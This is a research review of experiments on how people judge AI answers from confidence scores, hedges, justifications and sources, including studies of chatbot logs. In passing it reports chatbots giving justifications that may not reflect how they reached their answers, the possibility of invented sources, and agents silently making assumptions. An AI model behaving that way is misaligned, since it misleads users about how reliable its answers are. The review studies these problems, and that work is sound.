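After one confident mistake, people rate the next answer with 90% confidence as almost 13 percentage points less likely to be right. They also rate an answer with 10% confidence as more likely to be right, because they now trust the scores less. A mistake at 50% confidence would leave w unchanged, since the log-odds of 50% is zero.

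The rate of 0.18 is only an illustration, and the fitted rates varied widely. In the reversed group, people who learned the signal had a rate of 0.50 for w after the AI's mistakes, compared with 0.015 for those who did not learn it. The learners ended with an average w of −2.15. The others ended at 0.01, so they had stopped believing the scores but had not worked out how to use them.

With the overconfident AI, baseline trust changed more after wrong answers (a rate of 0.46) than after right ones (0.29). Li and Steyvers conclude that people prioritize the most informative feedback. However, the model keeps each person's rates fixed from the first trial, so it doesn't explain how people could have known which feedback would be informative.

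The model also infers beliefs from choices. It assumes that someone who thinks the AI has a 70% chance of being right will answer "correct" 70% of the time, even though always answering "correct" would earn more. So a participant who seems to have become more confident in the AI may just have become more consistent. The model's predictions matched 75% of people's choices.

### An unusually easy signal

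Fifty trials took people about nine minutes, which is a short time to learn what a signal is worth, but Li and Steyvers made theirs easy to learn. The distributions they used imply that when the "standard" AI stated 70% confidence, it was right more than 99% of the time. Even the standard AI therefore had a large expected calibration error, and people only needed to find a cut-off rather than learn a probability for each score.

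Confidence scores from real models usually overlap much more. Semantic entropy, for example, had an AUROC of 0.70 on one dataset for language models. If a model is right half the time, someone using only such a score could judge its answers with at most about 64% accuracy. The feedback would also be harder to learn from, because confident answers would often be wrong even if the user understood the scores perfectly.

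The AI also made frequent mistakes, so participants had far more of them to learn from than users of a very accurate system would.

Participants also had no knowledge of their own to draw on. A doctor who can read the scan might notice sooner which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong, or might trust a mistaken first impression over the score. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

### Reliance as memory

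In *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation*, Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues (2021) explain reliance using ACT-R, a general computer model of human memory and decision-making, without any special mechanism for trust. Their version stores each experience as a situation, a choice and an outcome. To decide whether to use an automated aid, it retrieves similar situations, blends their outcomes into an expected outcome for each option, and picks the option with the best one.

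Memories that come to mind easily count for more. The activation of memory i is

$$A_i = \ln\Bigl(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\Bigr) + \text{noise},$$

where $t_j$ is the time since the j-th occasion on which it was used. An occasion 100 time units ago adds a tenth as much to the sum as an occasion one unit ago. Recent experiences therefore have an advantage, but many older ones can outweigh them.

The task was to find a target in an aerial image. An automated aid gave a location immediately but was right only 70% of the time, while a human commander was always right but took five seconds. The screen showed the age of the aid's data, the number of sensors that had detected the target, or both. The aid failed whenever the data were more than 24 hours old or came from a single sensor.

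The model estimated the aid's reliability at between 77% and 81%, depending on the display, and human participants' average ratings ranged from 74% to 82%. Both were somewhat above the true figure. The display had a larger effect on when the model avoided the aid. With one of the two cues, about 48% of its requests to the commander came on trials where the aid would have failed, compared with 81% with both.

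Lebiere and colleagues then simulated extra failures that cut the aid's reliability to about 63%. Without these failures, the model chose the commander 28% of the time when it was given only the age of the data. This rose to 40% when the failures were spread throughout the session and 49% when they all came in the first third. Concentrating them in the middle third had about the same effect as spreading them out.

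Early failures matter more because the model has few successes to offset them. It then uses the aid less, which leaves fewer chances to register any improvement in the aid. Okamura and Yamada warned of the same problem with distrustful users. Participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment did not face this problem, because they saw whether the AI was right even when they had rejected its answer. Lebiere and colleagues did not test the effect of early failures on people.

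### After a run of confident mistakes

*A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) tested how people responded to a temporary fault in an AI's confidence scores. Participants saw 60 answers from a simulated question-answering system, each with a confidence score. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers. Participants judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment and then learned the truth. The system gave some participants one to nine wrong answers in a row with 70% to 100% confidence, starting at the eleventh question. Its scores then became informative again.

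On the last 20 questions, people who had seen five of these mistakes still bet less than people who had seen none, an average of 5.3 cents compared with 6.8 cents. Their judgments were almost as accurate again, at 90% compared with 92%. Accuracy was 84% for people who had seen nine mistakes.

Dhuliawala and colleagues describe this as very slow recovery. But the system had been confidently wrong five times without explanation, and participants could not know that the fault was over, so some lasting caution was reasonable, even if it cost them money in this game.

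Five right answers that the AI gave with very low confidence reduced people's bets less than five confident mistakes did. But people then earned almost as little, 4.2 cents per question compared with 4.0 cents after the confident mistakes. They earned 5.2 cents when the AI showed neither fault.

### When reliability changes

In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the AI's confidence meant the same thing in all 50 trials. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* (Strickland, Farrell and colleagues, 2024) compared eight models of how people respond when a system's reliability changes. The data came from 240 students who classified ships with an automated aid. After each of 120 or 160 cases, the students learned the right answer and estimated the chance that the aid's next answer would be right. In seven of the eight conditions, the aid's reliability changed at least once without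 warning. The students' estimates moved towards the new level but lagged behind it.

The model that fitted best overall keeps two running estimates of reliability, r, and updates both with the same rule:

$$r \leftarrow r + \alpha\,(g - r).$$

One estimate changes slowly, with an average learning rate (α) between 0.01 and 0.04 depending on the condition, and the other changes fast, with a rate between 0.11 and 0.44. People report the slow estimate unless the two differ by more than a threshold, in which case they report the fast one. In the table, both estimates start at 90%, and the settings are the averages from one condition: learning rates of 0.03 and 0.35 and a threshold of 31 percentage points.

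| Event | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Reported estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| The aid is wrong | 87% | 59% | 87% |
| The aid is wrong again | 85% | 38% | 38% |
| The aid is right | 85% | 60% | 85% |

The same person can therefore seem both jumpy and stubborn. Two mistakes in a row cause alarm, and one success largely removes it. But if the aid's reliability drops from 90% to 50%, the slow estimate takes about 23 cases to fall halfway, to 70%.

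These settings are averages, and individuals differed a lot. Among students whose answers clearly favoured one model, a model with no learning best fitted between 7% and 47%, depending on the condition.

*Trust Calibration for Joint Human/AI Decision-making in Dynamic and Uncertain Contexts*, by Marusich, Files and colleagues, uses the term *hysteresis* for the lag between a change in a system and the change in people's trust. It also describes a negativity bias, in which failures change trust more than successes do, and a tendency for trust to stabilize as people gain experience with a system of constant reliability. Stable trust is sensible while reliability stays constant, but it could make an experienced user slow to notice a change.

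Stated trust may hardly change even with feedback. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* (Holland and Neyedli, 2025) used blue and orange images and the same changes in reliability as Holland and colleagues, but told people the right answer after every trial. Trust ratings still did not follow the aid's rise from 50% to 100% reliability or its fall from 100% to 50%. People who started with the perfect aid rated their trust higher throughout, even when the aid was no better than chance. Their accuracy fell along with the aid's reliability, which suggests that they kept relying on it.

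An unchanged rating doesn't prove that someone has learned nothing. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed 7,200 trials in which 240 people used AI for grammar, travel and image questions. After feedback on each answer, people rated the chance that the AI would be right in future, and 67.3% of these ratings were identical to the previous one. Overall, ratings moved about half as far as they would under Bayesian updating (a slope of 0.49). Among the ratings that changed, the slope was 0.95. This slope is higher partly because it excludes every case where someone should have changed their rating and did not.

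The Bayesian calculation itself shows why people might leave the slider alone. Suppose that someone's prior belief is 70% and carries as much weight as ten earlier cases, a value that Biswas and colleagues used for many participants. One more right answer should raise the belief to

$$\frac{10 \times 0.70 + 1}{10 + 1} \approx 73\%.$$

Someone who rounds to the nearest 10% would not report that change, but rounding is unlikely to be the whole explanation. People who never changed their ratings in 30 trials ended with an average error of about 30 percentage points in their estimates of the AI's accuracy, compared with 21 for the others.

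### Learning when feedback is late or absent

All of these participants learned the truth almost immediately, whereas an analyst in Tomsett and colleagues' coalition might wait hours or never learn it. In Li and Steyvers's model, there is no prediction error without an outcome, so b and w keep their starting values. With the average starting values, a person would judge any answer above about 30% confidence to be more likely right than wrong, whereas the best cut-off for the overconfident AI was 75%. Lebiere and colleagues leave the effect of delayed feedback to future research.

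People can partly replace feedback with their own judgment. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, asked 46 people which of two boxes held more dots and gave them advice from four simulated advisers. Half of the participants never learned the right answers, but they still came to favour accurate, well-calibrated advisers. Pescetelli and Yeung propose that people check whether an adviser agrees with them and give more weight to the cases where they feel sure.

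Agreement is a much weaker signal than the truth. If a person is right with probability a, an adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent, they agree on a two-way choice with probability

$$aq + (1-a)(1-q).$$

Participants were right about 71% of the time. At that accuracy, they would agree about 63% of the time with an adviser who is right 80% of the time, and about 54% of the time with one who is right 60% of the time. A 20-point difference in accuracy therefore produces a difference of only about 8 points in agreement. Someone who is only guessing agrees with every adviser half the time, so they can't use agreement to judge which advisers are more accurate.

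The method can also mislead people when the AI's errors are not independent of their own. An AI that makes the same mistakes as its user will agree with them on those mistakes and look more reliable than it is. In the coalition, if an enemy vehicle were disguised well enough to fool both the analyst and the classifier, their agreement would raise the analyst's trust in the classifier.

People do not always learn from agreement, either. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports an experiment on AI recommendations without explicit feedback in which the group as a whole showed no learning over time. People's responses depended on their confidence and on whether the advice confirmed what they already thought.

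An assistant could instead do the learning itself by estimating a user's response bias, c, from recent decisions. It could then choose between a disclaimer, a request for more information and no message, based on which had led to the most accurate decisions. But the assistant needs data on whether its advice was right to calculate c, so it depends on feedback as much as the user does.

Telling people that an AI's confidence is miscalibrated can lower their trust even when the AI is right more often than its confidence implies. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), this information made people trust an overconfident AI less. It also lowered trust in an underconfident AI's predictions, from an average rating of 4.99 to 4.42.

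Practice before deployment is more promising. Marusich and colleagues recommend repeated practice with feedback, and cite experiments in which it improved the decisions people made using displays of uncertainty. On a different task with a new display, people who had practised were much faster than those who had not, but no more accurate. A coalition analyst could practise on archived images with known answers.

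What the analyst learned would stay valid only while the classifier's confidence scores kept the same meaning, which can change with the unfamiliar inputs that worry Tomsett and colleagues. If new conditions made the classifier overconfident, the analyst would keep reading its scores as they had learned to in practice, with little or no feedback to correct the mistake.

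## Experiments with uncertainty in chatbot answers

In the learning experiments, an AI's answers came with confidence scores. Chatbots don't usually show such scores, so users have to judge an answer from its text. That is harder, because one answer can contain many claims, some right and some wrong, and the text reads fluently either way. Chatbots also tend to justify their answers without being asked, and these justifications may not reflect how they reached the answers.

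### Wording and length as cues

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well a model's answers convey its confidence to readers. They asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to exam or trivia questions from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from its token probabilities. The researchers chose questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

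People overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the exam questions. They were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60 (a d′ of about 0.3), compared with 0.75 to 0.78 (a d′ of about 1) for the models' own confidence. The models' confidence contained useful information about their mistakes that their explanations didn't convey.

In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", whatever their actual confidence. They also varied the length of the explanations. Long ones typically had 64 to 115 words, short ones had 24 to 34, and some answers had no explanation. People's estimates followed the wording closely and also rose with length, even though the long explanations made people no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

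To estimate the effect of wording that matches the model's confidence, Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the ratings where the two happened to match. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. However, their own answers to the exam questions were no more accurate. When people chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. As in Zhang and colleagues' income task, knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people who had no better answer to give. The benefit to people's estimates might be larger in practice, because nobody in the experiment used a chatbot whose hedges were informative consistently enough to be worth learning to interpret.

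Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. In a trivia task described in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% that began "I'm pretty confident it's". These figures are rough, because they are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase. Even so, a developer who wants a phrase to mean "about 70% likely" would need to test it on readers.

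### Hedges at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges on people who had to act on the answers. They gave 404 crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to answer with a quick search. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine. The researchers had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and four of the eight were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with a general hedge such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so they did not indicate whether an answer was right.

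| Group | Agreed with the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| General hedges on half | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced participants' agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. General hedges had smaller effects that were not significant. People without the AI did best, which is less surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

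An exploratory analysis of right and wrong answers suggests that random hedges made people more accurate by making them more reluctant to accept the hedged answers, not by making them better at judging those answers. In the first-person group, people accepted about 92% of right answers and 56% of wrong ones when there was no hedge, and 89% and 48% when there was one. By the usual formulas, d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was almost the same (1.26 without a hedge and 1.29 with one). The response bias, c, rose from −0.79 to −0.59, which means people were less inclined to accept an answer when it was hedged.

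But the first-person group was better overall at telling right answers from wrong ones than the group that saw no hedges, which accepted 88.5% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones (a d′ of 0.76). This is probably because hedges prompted people to check. Participants could search the web, and the first-person group reported doing so for 34% of hedged answers, compared with 23% of unhedged ones. Seeing some hedges may also have made them more careful with the unhedged answers. This explanation is tentative because the groups with and without hedges did not differ significantly in how much they reported searching overall.

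The hedges also made people in the first-person group less willing to use the system in future. They rated their intention at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for people who saw no hedges. This reluctance would be a drawback with a system that is usually right.

### Justifications, sources and contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) separated the effect of a chatbot's justifications from the effect of its sources. Each of 308 people answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. For each question, they saw an answer from a fictional chatbot, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with a paragraph of justification, three links, both or neither. The d′ and c values here are calculated from the group averages.

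| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Justification | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

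Justifications mostly lowered c, as explanations had in Bansal and colleagues' experiment. One would expect this, because the researchers told ChatGPT which answer to defend, so a wrong answer came with about as good a case as a right one. In an earlier study, nine of 16 people took ChatGPT's justifications as a somewhat faithful account of how it reached its answers, which would make a fluent case for a wrong answer even more misleading.

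Sources hardly changed c but raised d′ by about 0.5, even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When people opened a link beside a wrong answer, they answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% when they didn't. The link may not account for the whole difference, because people chose whether to click. After clicking, they still accepted the wrong answer nearly two thirds of the time.

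The links in this experiment were real and mostly accurate. Some participants wrote that the mere presence of sources made an answer more credible, so a chatbot could gain the same credibility undeservedly by inventing sources, and its links would then be trust junk.

People also noticed when a justification contradicted itself. One answer claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of wrong answers with contradictions and 83% of wrong answers with consistent justifications. But only three of the twelve wrong answers contained a contradiction, and the researchers had not planted them, so those three questions may have been easier to get right. A contradiction is a good trust cue because none of the right answers had one, but users can't rely on it to catch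 most wrong answers.

### Marking the answer, the step or the word

A single hedge or percentage can't show which part of a long answer is doubtful. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays help. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions from the same collection that Kim and colleagues had used in 2024. Everyone read the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong, and could open the links in an answer or use a search panel. Each group of 48 people had a different display:

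- **No uncertainty:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** a bar showing one uncertainty percentage, which the model had stated itself.
- **Each step:** a diagram linking the main claim to arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage.
- **Each word:** a heat map in which a darker red background meant that the model had given the word a lower probability.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Accuracy |
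|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| Each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Each word | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

Marking each word made the odds of agreeing with the AI 1.62 times as high as with no display. The two coarser displays didn't change agreement significantly, but they made people less confident in their own answers, by 0.23 standard deviations for the whole-answer bar and 0.40 for the step diagram.

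The step diagram also reduced outside checking. People who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% for those with no display (an odds ratio of 0.42), and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. The reported odds ratio for searching is 0.81, although the percentages imply about 0.63. People who saw the diagram also said more often that they had based their answer on the AI (74% compared with 68%, an odds ratio of 1.87). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. One participant said they hadn't verified anything because the AI tool seemed to "summarize all key information".

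No display significantly changed accuracy, and that says something about judgment as well as performance. If H is the share of right answers that people accept and F the share of wrong ones, and the AI is right half the time on yes-or-no questions, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}H + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-F) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(H-F).$$

Accuracy can rise only if the gap between H and F widens. With word-level marks, agreement rose by almost six percentage points but accuracy stayed about the same, so people must have accepted more right and wrong answers in roughly equal numbers.

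One plausible reason is that the red marks show uncertainty about wording, which often doesn't coincide with factual errors. If only a few words in an answer are red, the rest might then look as though it had been checked. Some participants used the marks to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the displays also differed in how the researchers calculated and presented the uncertainty. Only the step diagram set out arguments for and against the claim. Villavicencio and colleagues reply that each level of detail needs its own method in practice, so using one method for all three would have been unrealistic. Their results are best read as a comparison of three products. The rise in agreement was also only just significant and was one of many comparisons.

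The flat accuracy is not strong evidence against showing uncertainty, either. The researchers wanted to reflect current practice, in which uncertainty scores are often overconfident, so they didn't choose answers with good scores. They had also planned the experiment to detect roughly a doubling of the odds, so they could have missed a moderate improvement. The questions were hard enough that checking didn't always help. One participant who described checking carefully on the web and felt very confident got half of them wrong.

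### Hedges in the right place

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) directly tested how much it matters which answers an AI hedges. In the study's puzzle, a person describes a piece, such as "the pink spiral", and an AI picks it from 24 similar pieces and places it on a board the person can't see. *Referential uncertainty* is uncertainty about which object a description refers to. If there are two pink spirals, the AI may pick the wrong one and report that it has placed "the pink spiral".

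In the experiment, 210 people read recorded exchanges and decided whether to accept each move or do something else, such as undo it or ask the AI to explain. Each participant saw one of five versions of the exchanges. The AI, GPT-4.1, had chosen the right piece 36% of the time. The d′ and c values are again calculated from group averages.

| What people saw | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | d′ | c |
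|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Description, with hedges where the model was unsure | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Original message and the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 0.90 | 0.07 |

With the original messages, people could not tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A precise description of the piece helped a lot because people could compare it with the piece they had in mind, even though the AI sounded no less confident. Like the highlighted paths in Vasconcelos and colleagues' mazes, the description made errors easy to see.

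The two versions with hedges used the same wording and differed only in which moves they hedged. They made people almost equally cautious (c = −0.14 and −0.13). In one version, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, and people did about as well as those who could see the board. No real product could place hedges this way, because it would have to know which moves were wrong.

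In the other version, a hedge appeared when the model's stated beliefs about the pieces were spread widely enough. Of the 42 moves it flagged, 29 (69%) were wrong, which is hardly better than flagging moves at random when 64% of them are wrong. People accepted the right moves that it flagged 49% of the time, compared with 87% for the same moves without hedges. Poelitz and colleagues conclude that such hedges can do more harm than good. The hedges clearly didn't help people tell right moves from wrong ones, but the evidence for harm is weaker than that conclusion suggests, because people who saw these hedges were not significantly worse at it than people who saw only descriptions.

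The model's uncertainty was a poor guide partly because it hardly changed when the researchers added pieces similar to the target, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. The model often became confident about the wrong piece instead of dividing its confidence between the candidates. The newer models GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 also became much less accurate with only a small rise in uncertainty. GPT-5 asked for clarification on only 17% of instructions, and GPT-5.5 on only 6%.

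Random hedges helped participants in Kim and colleagues' 2024 study, but these slightly better hedges didn't help the puzzle participants. This may be because the medical questions in the 2024 study came with links and participants could search the web, so a hedge could prompt them to look for evidence. The puzzle participants were reading a recording of a board they couldn't see. A hedge on a right move gave them a reason to reject it, and they had no way to check that it was right.

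This suggests that a cue can help people reject wrong answers in particular in two ways. It can vary with whether the answer is right, as the contradictions and well-placed hedges did, or it can make the answer easier to check, as the sources and descriptions did. Length, persuasive justifications and randomly placed hedges do neither by themselves, and only raise or lower people's reliance on right and wrong answers alike.

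### Agents on long tasks

Many AI systems now work as agents, taking dozens of steps before they report a result. If a signal partway through predicts how the task will end, it could save a user from waiting for a bad answer.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, found that a model's stated confidence mostly doesn't predict whether it will succeed until the end of a task. They ran five open-weight models on difficult research questions, many of which required long web searches, and had each model state its confidence from 0 to 100 at every step. At the end of the task, stated confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any measure based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. In terms of d′, that is a rise from about 0.4 at the halfway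 point to 1.5 at the end, mostly at the last step.

This seems to be because agents keep changing the direction of their search. On one set of questions, 87% of runs included at least one change, with an average of 8.5 per run. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches. The fourth search led it to the right man, and its final confidence was 95%. A user watching the score might have stopped the agent just before it succeeded.

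Li and colleagues therefore recommend letting an agent finish and using its final confidence to decide whether to start again, which worked better in their tests than stepping in midway. The tests involved no users, so they don't show how people would respond to a running confidence score. But people who believed the score would, for most of the task, be relying on a signal only a little better than chance.

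People who delegate long tasks may want something other than a score. Participants in *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026), a study of how people hand over such tasks, wanted agents to show rough drafts, do test runs and check in at sensible moments. These let a user judge the work itself, much as a precise description let people judge the puzzle moves. *AgentGUI* (2026) presents an interface for watching and redirecting several agents, and reports that it made the agents' activity easier to follow in a small user study.

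On a long task, an agent may also make an important choice without mentioning it, for example by filling a gap in the instructions with an assumption. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a benchmark for software that looks for such choices and points the user to the evidence for each one. A confidence score wouldn't reveal these choices, because an agent can be justifiably confident that it completed a task the user didn't ask for.

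## Interviews, surveys and records of real use

In most experiments with chatbot answers, the researchers chose the questions, whereas people who use chatbots for their own purposes decide what to ask and whether an answer is worth checking. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) asked such people what they want from confidence scores and sources, then tested how they react to both. They interviewed eight people, surveyed 1,000 and ran an experiment with 5,151. Four of the six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which makes its own chatbot, but the funding they acknowledge came from European Union and Danish sources.

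### What people take "confidence" to mean

The interviewees were American chatbot users aged 16 to 29. They looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a medicine's side effects, with its confidence shown in several ways. They agreed that they wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but disagreed about what a figure like 85% would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already "double-checked" its answer, so the user didn't need to check it. Several switched between meanings during the interview.

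These interpretations call for different behaviour. If an answer makes ten claims and 85% is the share that is accurate, the reader should expect one or two false claims and look for them. If 85% is the chance that the whole answer is right, it probably contains no errors. Someone who thinks the chatbot has already checked the answer has no reason to look for any. Better model calibration wouldn't fix this, because readers can misinterpret even a perfectly accurate score.

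The interviewees were also much less forgiving of confident mistakes than of needless caution. One said they would probably stop using AI if a high-confidence answer turned out to be wrong. But a well-calibrated chatbot is wrong in about one of every seven answers it gives with 85% confidence, so this person would probably soon stop using it even though its stated confidence was accurate.

Most interviewees wanted sources as well. Some saw a link as a sign that the chatbot had done research, though others had followed links to websites that did not exist. They admitted they might not click when in a hurry, and preferred to see the relevant excerpt beside the claim it supported.

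### How people say they check

The survey, in May 2025, covered 1,000 US adults who used a chatbot at least once a month. Of these, 947 said they verified answers some of the time, 14 said they always did and 39 said they never did. Those who verified answers mostly searched online, looked at the chatbot's sources or read what other people had written about the topic. The least common methods were asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots.

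Respondents would have had to ask for a confidence score, so that ranking doesn't show that people would ignore one on the screen. Knowing when a chatbot was not confident was important to 79% of respondents for health advice, 59% for everyday questions and 42% for role-play and games. About 95% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of a chatbot's answers.

### Ratings before and after the truth

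The experiment gives reason to doubt that self-assessment. Each participant studied one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some answers were badly wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day or to start the drug at five times the usual dose.

Participants saw the answer with one of six displays: a confidence label, a larger confidence bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons with confident or doubtful wording, or nothing extra. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence without regard to whether the answer was right. Among people who saw some indication of confidence, the average ratings of accuracy, from 1 to 5, were:

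| Answers | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Right | 3.77 |
| Wrong | 3.62 |
| Shown with high confidence | 3.77 |
| Shown with low confidence | 3.62 |

An arbitrary label therefore affected people's ratings as much as whether the answer was correct, and both effects were small. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about 0.17 standard deviations (a d′ of roughly 0.17), so people could hardly tell the two apart.

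The choice of display also mattered little. Trust was highest with the plain confidence label and the source icons, and lowest with percentages, which most of the interviewees had preferred. Lower trust was appropriate for the wrong answers, so this result doesn't make percentages a bad cue. Trust may also have been lower because "30%" sounds worse than "low confidence".

Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the differences in trust between displays disappeared, while the difference between right and wrong answers became very large (1.94 standard deviations). This is desirable, since a confidence label adds no useful information once people know whether the answer is right. But chatbot users seldom find that out, so they may act on their initial trust, which the display did affect slightly.

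On average, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence answer and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one. Warren and colleagues suggest that chatbots should therefore lean towards understating their confidence. I'm not convinced, because people who saw high confidence generally started with a better opinion of the chatbot, so their trust had further to fall. Understated confidence also gives users a reason to reject good answers.

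The paper also suggests that confidence indicators work less well for medical questions, where people say they need them most, but the evidence for this is weak. Medical answers got lower ratings overall, but the effect of high or low confidence on rated accuracy did not differ significantly between topics. Participants also had no decision to make and no working links to open, so the experiment measured first impressions and can't show whether an indicator would have changed what anyone did.

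### Claims of evidence in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied the messages users sent after real chatbot answers. The data came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people shared publicly, and WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations released with the users' consent. The two collections yielded 489,283 pairs of an answer and the user's next message. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation.

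Of the answers in those 368,644 pairs, 31.9% invoked an outside authority, such as by saying "research suggests" or referring to experts. Only 1.33% contained an explicit web address, so these appeals rarely came with a source the user could open. A chatbot can write "research suggests" whether or not any research exists, so the phrase by itself is a poor trust cue.

Both figures are rough. A person reviewed about 20 of the answers that the software had flagged for invoking authority and found that only 67% did. Applying that rate would lower 31.9% to about 21%, still 16 times the share with a web address. The 1.33% probably understates how often users saw sources. The ChatGPT and Gemini records have no separate field for sources shown on the screen, and even Perplexity, a search product built around citations, had web addresses in only 0.5% of its recorded answers.

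### Checking, challenging and moving on

Biswas and Lin used a language model to sort the users' replies into three kinds. *Checking* means asking for evidence or confirmation, as in "Are you sure?". *Challenging* means saying the answer is wrong or proposing a different one. *Accepting* means continuing without visibly doing either. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the answers.

The table shows how strongly some features of an answer were associated with each kind of reply. A ratio of 1 means no association. The estimates adjust for the conversation's opening topic, the length of the answer, the chatbot model and several other factors.

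| Feature of the answer | Checking relative to accepting | Challenging relative to accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 1.10 | 1.04 |
| Suggestion to verify | 1.23 | 1.24 |
| Disclaimer | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| Refusal | 1.83 | 2.09 |

Uncertain language was the only feature that favoured one kind of scrutiny over the other by a statistically significant amount. It favoured checking by a ratio of 1.06 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.10), which is a small effect. If users checked 100 answers without uncertain language for every 700 they accepted, they would check 106 answers with uncertain language for every 700 they accepted.

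The association was stronger in conversations that began with a request for technical help, where the ratio was 1.26. In these conversations, users were slightly more likely to check an uncertain answer and less likely to challenge it. This may be because a user whose program still fails can try a doubtful suggestion and report back, whereas someone asking about history has fewer ways to check an answer.

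Scrutiny was also concentrated in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged more than 70% of answers. After challenging one answer, users challenged the next 34.6% of the time, compared with 10.1% after accepting one. Most of that gap remained when Biswas and Lin shuffled the order of replies within each conversation, so it mainly reflects differences between conversations. It isn't clear from the records whether the most sceptical conversations had suspicious users, hard questions or unusually bad answers.

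### What a log leaves out

A user's next message is weak evidence of trust. Someone can disbelieve an answer and still move on to another question because the point wasn't worth arguing about. Users can also check an answer outside the chat without mentioning it. If a web search confirms the answer, the user will probably carry on, which counts as accepting. If the search shows that the answer was wrong, the user may come back and say so, which counts as challenging, or may leave for good, so that there is no next message and the answer isn't in the data.

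The associations also do not show that a feature caused the reply. A hard question can make both the answer uncertain and the user doubtful. In a version of the analysis with simpler adjustments, users were much more likely to check (1.73) and challenge (1.86) answers that included a web address. This is probably because chatbots give links when the facts are in dispute or when a sceptical user has asked for them, rather than because links make people suspicious.

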